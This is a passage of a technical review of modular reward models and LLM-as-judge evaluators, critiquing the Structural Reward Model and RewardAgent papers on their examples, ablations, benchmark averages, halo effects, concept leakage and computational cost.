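Asking the module for reasons makes its score easier to understand but doesn't guarantee that the reasons are good. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People chose the better answer on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice. Twelve language-model judges then did the same. The judges could write reasons that supported their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts.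 A team that checks only whether the reasons match the score would miss these errors.

### The caffeine example

Liu and colleagues illustrate their system with the prompt "Discuss the health effects of daily caffeine consumption." The answer people preferred says that moderate intake may improve cognitive performance and cites recent research. The rejected answer says that coffee causes heart disease and bone loss, and relies on a 1995 study in the "Journal of Old Medicine". The journal's name suggests that the example is invented.

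Without side branches, the reward model gave the preferred answer 0.52 and the rejected one 0.68. With them, the scores were 0.91 and 0.32. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the preferred answer's chance of winning rose from about 46% to about 64%, a modest change when the other answer is so much worse. However, all the scores lie between 0 and 1, so Liu and colleagues may have passed them through a logistic function. If so, the chance rose from about 34% to about 96%.

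| Side branch | Text about the preferred answer | Text about the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Fits modern research and the prompt | Relies on an outdated study |
| Entity | Coffee lowers cardiovascular risk | Coffee affects the digestive system |
| Fact-checking | Passed | Failed: the study was retracted in 2005 |
| Style | Academic | Academic |
| Quality | No repetition | No repetition |

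Liu and colleagues label the two columns of these texts "without" and "with" side branches. But a reward model without side branches produces no such texts, and the content of the columns clearly matches the two answers.

The full system ranked this pair correctly and the ordinary reward model didn't, but the example doesn't show which text made the difference, or whether any did. Liu and colleagues train their reward model on inputs that include the analyses, so the second pair of scores presumably comes from a network with different weights as well as a longer input. They also added all five texts at once.

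The style and quality texts in the table are the same for both answers, so they are unlikely to explain why one score rose by 0.39 and the other fell by 0.36. Liu and colleagues credit two of the other three branches, semantic and entity. They don't mention the fact-checking branch here, although their ablation found that removing it hurt accuracy most. That branch is at least as plausible a cause, since the "failed" in its output is the plainest criticism in the table.

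The entity texts are also a weak explanation of the score because each one leans towards the answer it accompanies. The branch supplied a benefit of coffee for the answer that praises it and a drawback for the answer that condemns it. A person could read the drawback as mild support for the rejected answer.

### The Apollo 11 figure

Liu and colleagues' diagram of the system uses a prompt about the challenges and meaning of the Apollo 11 moon landing. The preferred answer lists three technical challenges and mentions 382 kg of lunar samples. The rejected answer is a literary account of courage and a silver ship, and the printed part doesn't give the samples' weight.

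The fact-checking text for the rejected answer reads "Verification failed, the sample weight is 21.55 kg (not 382 kg)". The correction is right, since 382 kg is roughly the total from all six Apollo landings, but the error is in the other answer, which passed. The fact-checking text for that answer gives a landing accuracy of 0.7 degrees, whereas the answer itself gives a docking accuracy within 0.5 degrees. Either these are different quantities and the text addresses a claim that isn't in the answer, or the text contradicts the answer even though the answer passed.

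The text that passed the 382 kg answer is beside an analysis that mentions three technical indicators and an academic style. That analysis fits only the 382 kg answer, so the mistake doesn't come from reading the diagram the wrong way round. Both answers are cut short in the diagram, so the literary one might repeat the 382 kg further on, but the fact-checker still approved an answer that plainly contains the error. Liu and colleagues may have mixed up the texts when they drew the diagram, in which case the branch wasn't at fault.

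The reward model gave the preferred answer 0.87 and the rejected one 0.43, which the diagram presents as a success. If the fact-checking texts influenced those scores, the model ranked the answers correctly partly for a false reason. A benchmark would count the pair as correct. Training on it would also make the reward model rely more on the fact-checker, because the fact-checker marked the answer people chose as "passed".

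The diagram is also the paper's best argument for readable output. Anyone who compares the evaluator's text with the answers can find the mistake in a minute, but a factuality score of 0.2 for the literary answer would have hidden it if shown alone. The style texts also describe both an academic report and a literary narrative as matching the style of the same short prompt, which suggests that the style branch doesn't discriminate much.

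### An exact split that isn't a causal one

*reward-lens* directly compares splitting a score into parts with finding its causes, though it does this for layers inside a reward model rather than for separate modules. It tests two 32-layer models, Skywork's scalar model and ArmoRM, each on about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

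Each layer has two parts. An attention part moves information between words, and a second part, called an MLP, processes the result. Every part adds a vector to a running total h, and the scalar model's final layer turns that total into the reward:

r = w · h + b

Here w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Because h is a sum and this last step is linear, the reward splits exactly into one contribution per part, plus contributions from the input and the constant. This split is called linear attribution. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

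Activation patching measures each part's causal effect on the reward. The developer ran the model on the preferred answer, replaced one part's output with that part's output for the rejected answer, and measured how much the reward changed. If the parts that contributed most also had the largest causal effects, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect across the 64 parts would be close to 1.

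| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed the most (5.60 reward units), but patching it had almost no effect on the reward, while patching the first MLP changed it by 30.31 units. The paper's explanation is that other paths can make up for losing a late part, but later layers can't recover what an early part fails to supply.

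These correlations are much weaker evidence than one would expect from 695 pairs. Patching all 64 parts takes about half an hour, so the developer did it for only one pair per dimension, or three pairs per model. For ArmoRM, the library also defaults to a plain average of the 19 outputs instead of the prompt-dependent weighting that produces the actual score. And a large effect in the first layer may show only that the model has to process the words before it can score them.

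Still, the result is a warning about text fusion, where the analyses pass through a deep network of this kind. Even a method that assigned each analysis an exact share of the score could give a large share to one whose removal would leave the score unchanged. The warning applies much less to a weighted sum of separate modules, because no later layer can compensate for a missing module. A module's contribution to the sum is also how much the reward would change if the module's score were set to zero.

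### Whether language-model judges keep criteria apart

A weighted sum explains little if every module measures the same general impression, a problem psychologists call the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes it as a global evaluation influencing judgements of individual attributes, and traces the idea to a 1920 study by Edward Thorndike.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested for such confusion by damaging one quality of a text at a time. One text was a summary of a chat in which Brian tells Josh that other tablets are better than Apple's. The edited summary said that Brian thinks Apple is the best brand, which was false but just as grammatical. After edits of this kind, GPT-3.5 lowered its score for contradiction by an average of 3.68 points, but it also lowered its scores for fluency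 by 2.80 and grammar by 2.78.

The models partly distinguished between the criteria. Spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score by 3.65 points and the informativeness score by only 0.61. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at changing a score when an edit should have affected it, but worse at leaving unrelated scores alone. Telling the models to judge only the stated criterion brought small, unstable improvements. These models are old, but GPT-3.5 also scored the features in Go and colleagues' best system.

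*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined four judges on a popular benchmark. Each judge compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, a halo effect that meant the five criteria carried little more information than one. Yet the criterion scores left between 26% and 90% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained, depending on the judge.

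High correlations don't prove halo by themselves, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model of each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty, then correlated what the model left unexplained. On the Brazilian essays, these leftover correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the twelve judges. An initial comparison suggested that this was at or above the level for trained people, but those people had graded different essays on different criteria. When judges and people graded the same English essays on the same traits, the median judge showed less halo than either human rater, at 0.19 compared with 0.36 and 0.47 on one set. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved because he ran the fairer comparison only after seeing the first result.

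Separate evaluators should help, because a model that judges one criterion per call can't carry over its impression of the previous one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) uses separate calls as its main method for this reason. Sunkavalli tested separate calls on six cheap models and found that they cut the median residual correlation between criteria from 0.31 to 0.16. This is the best evidence that splitting a judgement between modules separates the dimensions.

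Separate judgements aren't necessarily more accurate. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judging each criterion in a separate call made little difference on average to how well judges agreed with people. When the judges also had to give reasons, separate calls reduced agreement for every judge. This may be because a judge looking at a single criterion loses context that helps it interpret the answer. People preferred different answers on different criteria in 10.2% of pairs, so the separation matters in a minority of cases, but those are the cases in which a search team most needs to know which criterion failed.

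### Hidden information in named scores

Modules can also carry too much information. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input and then predict a label from the concept values. For example, a bird classifier might first estimate whether a bird has black wings and is medium-sized, then predict its species. This resembles score fusion, with concepts in place of dimensions.

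The hope was that the concepts would explain the label. In practice the concept values often carry information that the concepts' names don't cover, which is called leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c is the concept as a plain yes or no, ĉ is the predicted value between 0 and 1, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. Suppose that people like half of all accurate answers. Knowing only that an answer is accurate leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether people like it. If the accuracy module happens to output 0.95 for the accurate answers that people like and 0.85 for the others, its number removes that uncertainty completely. The leakage is 1 bit, and the reward is using something other than accuracy under accuracy's name.

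*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a classifier still reached high accuracy with uninformative or even empty concepts. The concept predictor and the classifier were trained one after the other, so training the stages separately doesn't prevent leakage. Restricting concepts to yes or no reduces leakage, though *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) still found some.

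Leakage also depends on the design. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained image classifiers after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, making the labels meaningless. A model that relied only on the labeled concepts would then do no better than guessing, or 10% on a ten-class task. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but an established design leaked strongly because its final layer could recover the class from continuous concept values.

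For evaluator modules, this favours yes-or-no criteria, like those of Gunjal and colleagues, over scores from 1 to 10 or the probabilities that Mu and colleagues use. But the risk that scores carry extra information is probably smaller than in image classifiers. Go and colleagues never train the scoring model on human choices, so it isn't trained to encode people's preferences in the decimals of its scores. Any extra information comes from the scoring model's existing tendencies, such as treating detail as factuality.

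Text fusion gives information a more direct way around the evaluators. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes designs with a bypass, in which the final predictor receives both the concepts and an unrestricted representation of the input. The Structural Reward Model has this form because its final network reads the original answer. RewardAgent also has a bypass, because it adds an ordinary reward model's score to the sum, but a team can see how many points that score contributed.

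Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage is often worth having. If a list of animal concepts leaves out scales, a model restricted to that list will be poor at recognising reptiles. Lists are usually incomplete, and when a needed concept is missing, even a restricted model can't fully explain its label. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to predict well after someone corrects their concepts, so that they still use the concepts alongside other information.

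This is a good defence of the bypass as an engineering choice, but it helps less with diagnosis, because a model can respond properly when someone corrects a concept and still give a low score for a reason that none of the concepts cover.

### Swapping one module's text

The same kind of intervention would test the Structural Reward Model directly. Without retraining the model, an engineer could keep the prompt, the answer and four of the analyses fixed, replace the fifth with its opposite, and score the answer again. This would show whether the text of that analysis affected a particular score, which can't be learned from an ablation that removes a whole branch and measures the average change in accuracy.

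Changing the answer as well would show which of the two the reward model relies on. Suppose the Apollo answer got these scores:

| Weight stated in the answer | Fact-check text: passed | Fact-check text: failed |
|---|---|---|
| 21.55 kg (correct) | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 382 kg (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Swapping the fact-checker's text changes the score by 0.40, while correcting the weight changes it by 0.05. In this invented case, the text faithfully explains the score, but any mistake by the fact-checker carries over almost fully into the reward. If the two effects were reversed, the reward model would be detecting the error itself, and the fact-check would explain little of the score. A reward model's scores are therefore less fully explained by the analyses it receives if it can overrule bad ones.

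The test needs controls, because any change to the input might move the score a little. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies whether a judge's score depends on an earlier judge's score, compares a plain prompt, one that mentions an earlier revision, and one that also includes a randomly chosen earlier score. The second prompt separates the effect of the score from that of the surrounding words. For a side branch, the equivalent control would be a paraphrase of about the same length with the same verdict, which should leave the reward unchanged.

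Testing whether the analyses explain the final score requires both paraphrasing them and making edits that should change the score. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), how steady a judge is under irrelevant edits does not limit how well it responds to relevant ones. A reward model that ignored every analysis would pass the paraphrase test perfectly, because rewording the analyses would not affect its score.

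When the final score is a weighted sum of the modules' scores, changing one module's score would only confirm the arithmetic. The useful test is to edit the answer in the way Hu and colleagues do, changing one fact and checking that the factuality score changes while the style score does not.

### Timing the engineers

Liu and colleagues don't report a swap test, or say whether they tested if the evaluators' analyses help people find faults, although diagnosis is their main argument for the design. A fairly simple experiment could test whether the analyses help. Researchers could plant known faults in a search system, such as a missing product database or a policy that overstates battery life, and give engineers the resulting bad answers. Some engineers would see only the score, some a free-form critique from a generative reward model, and some the five analyses. The researchers would record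 how long each engineer took and whether the diagnosis was right.

A fourth group should get analyses with planted errors like the one in the Apollo diagram. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models' evaluations often look coherent and plausible even when they are wrong, so a confident but mistaken fact-check might lead an engineer to repair the wrong component faster than a bare score would. Measuring only speed would then make the modules look better than they are.

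## Whether the evaluators repay the work of designing them

Even if engineers found faults faster by reading the five analyses, a team would still have to decide whether that justified building and maintaining five evaluators. Liu and colleagues concede that the work is substantial but report no hours or costs, and Peng and colleagues report none for RewardAgent. Both papers do describe the work involved and report how much accuracy each system gained.

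### The work, item by item

| Task | Structural Reward Model | RewardAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failure types | Cross-validation, quality checks, user complaints | Two weaknesses already known from other research |
| Building the modules | Five sets of filtered texts, five fine-tuned models | Prompts for existing language models |
| Keeping facts current | Product database with hourly updates | Optional Google search |
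| Choosing modules for a prompt | None (all five always run) | Two hand-written descriptions |
| Setting weights | None, but the reward model needs training on the new inputs | Every weight set to 1.0 |

Finding failure types takes a lot of work in the Structural Reward Model. A team that split its data into ten parts for cross-validation would train ten reward models before it built its first evaluator. Peng and colleagues avoided this work by choosing their two dimensions in advance, but a team that copies their choice may find that its own product fails in other ways.

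The two designs differ most in how their modules are built. An engineer could probably draft prompts like the six in RewardAgent's appendix within days, whereas each side branch needs its own data and training run.

The side branches don't save any labelling either. For their industrial test, Liu and colleagues used 1.8 million preference samples that professional annotators had labelled and reviewed, so they had to build the modules in addition to collecting the data an ordinary reward model needs. RewardAgent reuses ArmoRM and needs no new labels. The clearest figures for human effort come from two other systems that add scores. Go and colleagues needed about 500 comparisons to get stable weights, and Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers.

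Keeping an evaluator's facts current takes more than connecting it to a knowledge source. When Peng and colleagues had the factuality module search Google instead of relying on the language model's memory, the overall score fell from 72.5 to 70.3 with GPT-4o mini and from 63.2 to 62.5 with Llama. They suspect that the search results contained irrelevant material. A team that pays for a knowledge source may also have to pay someone to improve retrieval from it.

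Setting weights can take almost no time or a great deal. RewardAgent uses equal weights, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward with five weights that they "tuned empirically". They don't say how many settings they tried, and each trial could require another training run.

Much of this work has to be repeated for a new domain. A product database is no use to a hospital, and the faults that matter in shopping may be rare in medical advice. Reusing one judge everywhere can also make it less accurate in some domains. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that adding maths training to a generative reward model of 7 billion parameters lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%, and adding code lowered it to 68.0%. Safety training then raised it to 82.2%, but lowered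 accuracy on maths by more than a percentage point.

One team trained a separate judge for each of maths, code and safety, then used the three to train a single model by correcting its written judgements token by token. Across eight benchmarks, this model scored about 5% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on all three domains together. Separate evaluators can therefore be worth training even if only the single model is used afterwards. Each new domain still needs its own preference data and training run.

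### The Structural Reward Model's benchmark results

Liu and colleagues added side branches to two existing reward models, InternLM2-7B and InternLM2-20B. They tested the models on the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and IFBench. All figures are percentages.

| Test | 7B alone | 7B with branches | 20B alone | 20B with branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, normal | 72.6 | 78.4 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
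| RM-Bench, hard | 19.9 | 46.8 | 26.1 | 47.4 |
| JudgeBench | 56.2 | 58.7 | 61.7 | 59.8 |
| IFBench, simple | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| IFBench, normal | 61.7 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 68.7 |
| IFBench, hard | 55.7 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 64.6 |
| Overall, as published | 52.0 | 63.1 | 56.4 | 64.3 |

Side branches help by far the most in RM-Bench's hard setting, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Both models still score the wrong answer higher more than half the time, but much less often than they do without the branches.

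On the knowledge part of JudgeBench, the larger model's score fell from 61.7% to 59.8%. That part has only 154 pairs, so the drop amounts to about three pairs and the smaller model's gain to about four, too few for either change to mean much. The result is still disappointing, because the system's fact-checking branch ought to help on these questions.

The overall row exaggerates the improvement because the published averages use two different formulas. The figures for the models alone match an average of four numbers: RM-Bench normal, RM-Bench hard, JudgeBench, and IFBench with every pair counted equally. The figures with side branches match an average of three: RM-Bench, JudgeBench, and IFBench with its three subsets counted equally. The second formula gives the 20B model alone

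(50.25 + 61.7 + 67.2) / 3 = 59.7

and not 56.4. Its gain is then 4.6 points instead of 7.9. The 7B model alone rises from 52.0 to 55.5, which cuts its gain from 11.1 points to 7.6.

The mismatch probably arose because Liu and colleagues took their baselines from an earlier paper. All nine baseline rows in their table match, to the decimal, rows that Peng and colleagues published in February 2025. If Liu and colleagues reused those rows, the models "alone" are reward models that other developers trained and released. Liu and colleagues trained their versions further on inputs with the added texts, and they don't describe the preference data they used. Some of the remaining gain may come from that extra training.

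### The jump from 11.3 to 60.8

The paper's most striking result is for Llama3-8B Instruct, whose overall score rises from 11.3% to 60.8% with side branches. The starting score is suspicious because it is far below chance. On JudgeBench the model scored 2.6%, or four pairs out of 154. If it really preferred the wrong answer in the other 150, reversing its verdicts would make it about 97% accurate, which is implausible.

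The scoring rules more likely explain the model's low scores. Llama3-8B Instruct is a chatbot that Peng and colleagues prompted to act as a judge, and they don't explain why it scored low. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues have each pair of answers judged in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a strong preference for whichever answer comes first could explain a score close to zero. Such preferences are common in small models. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) found that a prompted Qwen3-8B, a newer model, changed its decision on 21.9% of items when the answers were swapped. The prompt and the scoring code also affect scores. *Verdict* (2025) lists the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 40.86% on JudgeBench.

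Liu and colleagues trained the version with side branches on preference pairs, rather than prompting it as a judge. It gives each answer its own score, so the order of the answers can't affect the verdict. The comparison changes the form of the judgement, the training and the input all at once. It lacks a control in which the same Llama model is trained on the same pairs without side branches.

The closest substitute in the table is Skywork's scalar reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B. It scores 60.6 by the same formula that gives the side-branch model 60.8, so ordinary reward-model training could account for nearly all of the increase.

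The later paper also leaves out several rows of the earlier table, including two systems that beat the best Structural Reward Model's score of 64.3. RewardAgent scored 72.5 with GPT-4o mini, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model used as a judge without any modules, scored 69.1. Both use stronger language models, so they aren't direct competitors on cost. But without them, the later table doesn't show that another hand-designed system had already scored about eight points higher.

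### Results after training a policy

Liu and colleagues' industrial test is a better-matched comparison. They trained InternLM2-20B with an ordinary reward model and with one that had side branches, then compared the results on about 150,000 test samples. They did this with PPO and GRPO, which are reinforcement learning algorithms, and with DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. For DPO, the reward model presumably chose the pairs.

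| Measure | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.1 → 81.6 | 81.7 → 84.0 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Factual knowledge | 78.8 → 81.9 | 80.6 → 82.1 | 80.6 → 82.4 |
| Hallucination (lower is better) | 14.5 → 8.6 | 15.1 → 8.8 | 13.7 → 8.2 |
| Creativity | 75.2 → 79.5 | 77.8 → 81.7 | 78.5 → 82.8 |
| Complex reasoning | 61.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 68.9 | 62.9 → 68.4 |

These results are the best evidence that the side branches are useful. Accuracy rises by only 2.2 to 3.5 points, but hallucination falls by 5.5 to 6.3 points, which is about 40% under every method. The test set is large enough to make sampling error tiny, though Liu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

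A team that wanted only higher accuracy had an easier option than designing side branches. With the ordinary reward model, switching from DPO to GRPO raised accuracy by 4.1 points, more than the side branches added under any method. But the switch lowered hallucination by less than a point. The designed modules helped mainly with the kind of fault they were built to catch.

The test has weaknesses too. The dataset is private, and Liu and colleagues don't define the measures or say who judged the answers. The side branches add five 8-billion-parameter models, and the baseline got no equivalent increase in computation, so a larger ordinary reward model might have closed some of the gap. And although they argue for modules in single-domain products such as search, the data ranges from code to creative writing, so the result doesn't show how much a search team would gain.

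Peng and colleagues ran a smaller test that outsiders can check. They sampled eight answers from Zephyr-7B, a small open model, to each of 20,000 instructions and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They then trained Zephyr on these pairs with DPO, once using pairs picked by ArmoRM and once using pairs picked by RewardAgent with modules running on small open models.

| Benchmark | Before training | ArmoRM | RewardAgent |
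|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |

The improvements are again on the dimensions that have modules. On TriviaQA, training with ArmoRM alone made the policy less accurate, and adding the modules did little more than prevent that loss. The advantage also depended on the data. When the reward models chose among answers that other language models had written, RewardAgent's lead on IFEval shrank to 0.8 points, and it fell slightly behind ArmoRM on TruthfulQA and CELLO.

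### Which modules are worth building

A team could save a lot of work by building only the modules that matter most. Liu and colleagues removed one side branch at a time to find out which those were.

| Side branch removed | Share of observed defects | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 15.4% | −13.2 | −14.6 | −12.3 |
| Semantic | 38.7% | −9.6 | −7.5 | −7.8 |
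| Entity, style or quality | 9.8% to 22.1% | −1.3 to −5.1 | −1.3 to −5.1 | −1.3 to −5.1 |

The last row gives a single range covering all three branches and all three benchmarks. Entity defects were the second most common type, yet removing the entity branch lowered scores by no more than 5.1 points on any benchmark. Removing the fact-checking branch lowered scores the most, although it targets a less common defect.

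But these drops seem too large to reflect what each branch adds. Adding all five branches changed the two InternLM models' JudgeBench scores by +2.5 and −1.9 points. If removing just the fact-checking branch lowers the score by 14.6 points, either model would fall to about 45%, far below its score with no side branches. The drop on IFBench is also strange, because its pairs differ in whether they obey the instruction's constraints, not in whether their facts are right.

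One explanation is that Liu and colleagues deleted the branch's text without retraining the reward model, which would leave the model with a kind of input it had never been trained on. They don't say whether they retrained it. If they didn't, the ablation shows how heavily a trained model depends on the branch. That is useful to a team worried about a branch breaking, but it doesn't show what the team would lose by never building the branch.

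Similar caution applies to the small effects of the style and quality branches. Tan and colleagues took both answers in each JudgeBench pair from the same model, partly to keep the style consistent, so a style branch can hardly help there. It might still be worth the work of designing it for customer service, but Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the ablation on their industrial data.

RewardAgent's ablation has a better control. Peng and colleagues replaced a module with a single prompt that asked the same language model to score the answer, rather than deleting the module. The difference in results shows what the designed steps add beyond that prompt.

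| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Factuality module replaced | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Instruction module replaced | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Both replaced | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Perfect routing | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| **Llama3-8B Instruct** | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Factuality module replaced | 51.9 | 51.6 | 65.8 |
| Instruction module replaced | 58.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
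| Both replaced | 44.8 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| Perfect routing | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

With GPT-4o mini, each module is clearly worth designing for the benchmark that matches it. The factuality module adds 19.1 points on RM-Bench, and the instruction module adds 15.1 on IFBench. Each makes little difference on the other's benchmark, and replacing the instruction module even raised the RM-Bench score by 1.6 points.

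The Llama version shows that poor routing between modules can cancel the benefit of a good one. On JudgeBench, the full system scored 52.9%, below the 55.5% it scored with both modules replaced by simple prompts and the 57.5% with only the instruction module replaced. When Peng and colleagues bypassed the router and always used the factuality module on this benchmark, accuracy rose to 73.1%.

In this test, perfect routing means that the researchers chose the module based on which benchmark a question came from. A general chatbot lacks this information, but a team with one product often has it. Peng and colleagues suggest that in well-defined settings a single suitable module may do better than the whole system. The two routing descriptions are among the easiest parts of RewardAgent to write, so testing them carefully could be a better use of time than adding a third module.

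### Adding more evaluators

Yang and colleagues varied the number of evaluators directly. Their system, Collaborative Reward Modeling, combines scores from several "agents" and uses the total to train a policy. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 3,800 maths examples. The first two agents check for problems such as repetition and unstable rewards, the third rates the quality of the reasoning, and the fourth creates synthetic training examples and adds outside knowledge.

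| Reward | GSM8K | Reasoning | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 19.64% | 0.659 | 0.190 | 0.553 |
| Two agents | 22.16% | 0.423 | 0.182 | 0.566 |
| Three agents | 22.87% | 0.398 | 0.190 | 0.538 |
| Four agents | 29.87% | 0.610 | 0.182 | 0.527 |

Going from two agents to four raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 7.7 points. In the RewardBench categories, the chat score did not change and the safety score fell slightly. Yang and colleagues present these results as evidence for collaboration between evaluators.

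The intermediate steps suggest that added evaluators may not account for most of the gain. The third agent, the clearest example of an added evaluator, contributed only 0.7 points. The other 7.0 points came with the fourth agent, which supplies data as well as feedback, so more or better training examples might have produced the same gain without any new evaluator.

All three versions also did worse than ordinary GRPO on the reasoning category, although the method is meant to improve reasoning. RewardBench tests judges, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how they used it on a policy, so it's unclear what the RewardBench columns measure here. The chat scores of about 0.18 are far below chance, much like Llama3-8B Instruct's scores as a prompted judge.

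### What newer reward models achieve without modules

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 and early 2025, and ordinary reward models have improved a lot since. In October 2026, Nandakishore tested Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a scalar model with no evaluator modules. It scored 92.3% on RM-Bench and 76.4% on JudgeBench, while a prompted 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 72.6% and 61.5%. These scores cover the full benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable with those that Liu and Peng and their colleagues reported on the chat and knowledge parts.

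In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put their effort into data. They started from 40 million preference pairs and trained on the best 26 million, using the plain Bradley-Terry method. In the first stage, people labelled some pairs, and language models labelled similar ones using the human labels as examples. The researchers then trained a reward model on the results, checked where it still made mistakes, and collected more pairs of that kind for the next round. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process continued without people.

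This also took a lot of human work, though again the paper doesn't report the hours. Annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging whether it was correct. They did these checks once, when they labelled the data, whereas a fact-checking module repeats them every time it scores an answer. Any team can also easily reuse the results by downloading the finished model.

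Even the smallest model in the series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 74.4% on the full RM-Bench and 67.6% on JudgeBench. The InternLM2-20B reward model, the larger of the two that the Structural Reward Model built on, scored 72.1% and 64.3%. In this comparison, better data raised scores more than having thirty times as many parameters did. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared several reward models based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and none of the variants with a modified training loss had a higher average score than the original.

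Benchmark scores can overstate how well any of these approaches works. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's maths questions, the result is often in a box in the preferred answer and after a heading in the rejected one, so a model can pick the right answer from the formatting alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on other benchmarks didn't consistently rise.

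RewardAgent does less well on the full benchmarks than on the parts its designers chose. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for its Llama version of 87.6% on RewardBench, 64.9% on RM-Bench and 51.9% on JudgeBench. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested ArmoRM, the reward model inside RewardAgent, by itself and got higher scores of 90.4%, 69.2% and 59.7%. The gaps aren't exact, because the figures come from different teams and the survey lists 620 JudgeBench pairs instead of the original 350. But the scores give no sign that modules for facts and formatting constraints help with maths, code or safety.

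The survey also covers three single models of about 7 billion parameters that reason before they judge. They score 70% to 74% on RM-Bench and 65% to 68% on JudgeBench, well ahead of RewardAgent. The survey finds "no uniform agentic advantage", where "agentic" describes judges that carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict. One such judge, TIR-Judge-8B, uses tools while it reasons. It scored 83.7% on RM-Bench but was only level with the single models on JudgeBench. You et al. caution that fixed pairs of answers only partly test whether a judge can find evidence it wasn't given.

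A team starting now would compare a module with a strong, free scalar model, but none of these papers tests whether side branches or checking modules improve a model that good. Ye and colleagues' critiques lowered the score of an already strong reward model, which suggests that a module offering only a second opinion may add little. A module that can look up yesterday's prices and specifications is more worth building, because older preference labels don't contain that information.

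## What evaluator text in the input costs, and the alternatives

A module that looks up yesterday's prices has to repeat the lookup for every answer it scores. In text fusion, the reward model then has to read the module's output. Liu and colleagues report that their system of five side branches takes only about a fifth longer than a scalar reward model, but the increase in computation is much larger.

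### Counting the computation

As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for every token it reads or writes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token.

Suppose a prompt and answer total 600 tokens, each of five side branches generates 80 tokens about them, and every model has 8 billion parameters. Each branch processes 680 tokens, so all five process 3,400. The reward model then processes the original 600 tokens and the 400 new ones, bringing the total to 4,400 tokens, or about 70 trillion operations. The table compares this with a scalar model and with a generative model that produces a 400-token critique. The last two columns give the times that Liu and colleagues report.

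| Reward model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Work relative to scalar | Seconds per 1,000 samples, public data | Seconds per 1,000 samples, industrial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 600 | 0 | 1.0 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| Generative | 600 | 400 | 1.7 | 92.5 | 106.1 |
| Structural | 4,000 | 400 | 7.3 | 22.8 | 25.4 |

By this count, the Structural Reward Model does 7.3 times as much work as the scalar model and 4.4 times as much as the generative one.

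Liu and colleagues concede that appended text makes the reward model's input long, but processing the 400 appended tokens accounts for only 9% of the computation here. Another 68% comes from the five branches each processing the same prompt and answer separately. The branches can't share this computation because LoRA gives each one slightly different weights, which produce different internal vectors for the same words.

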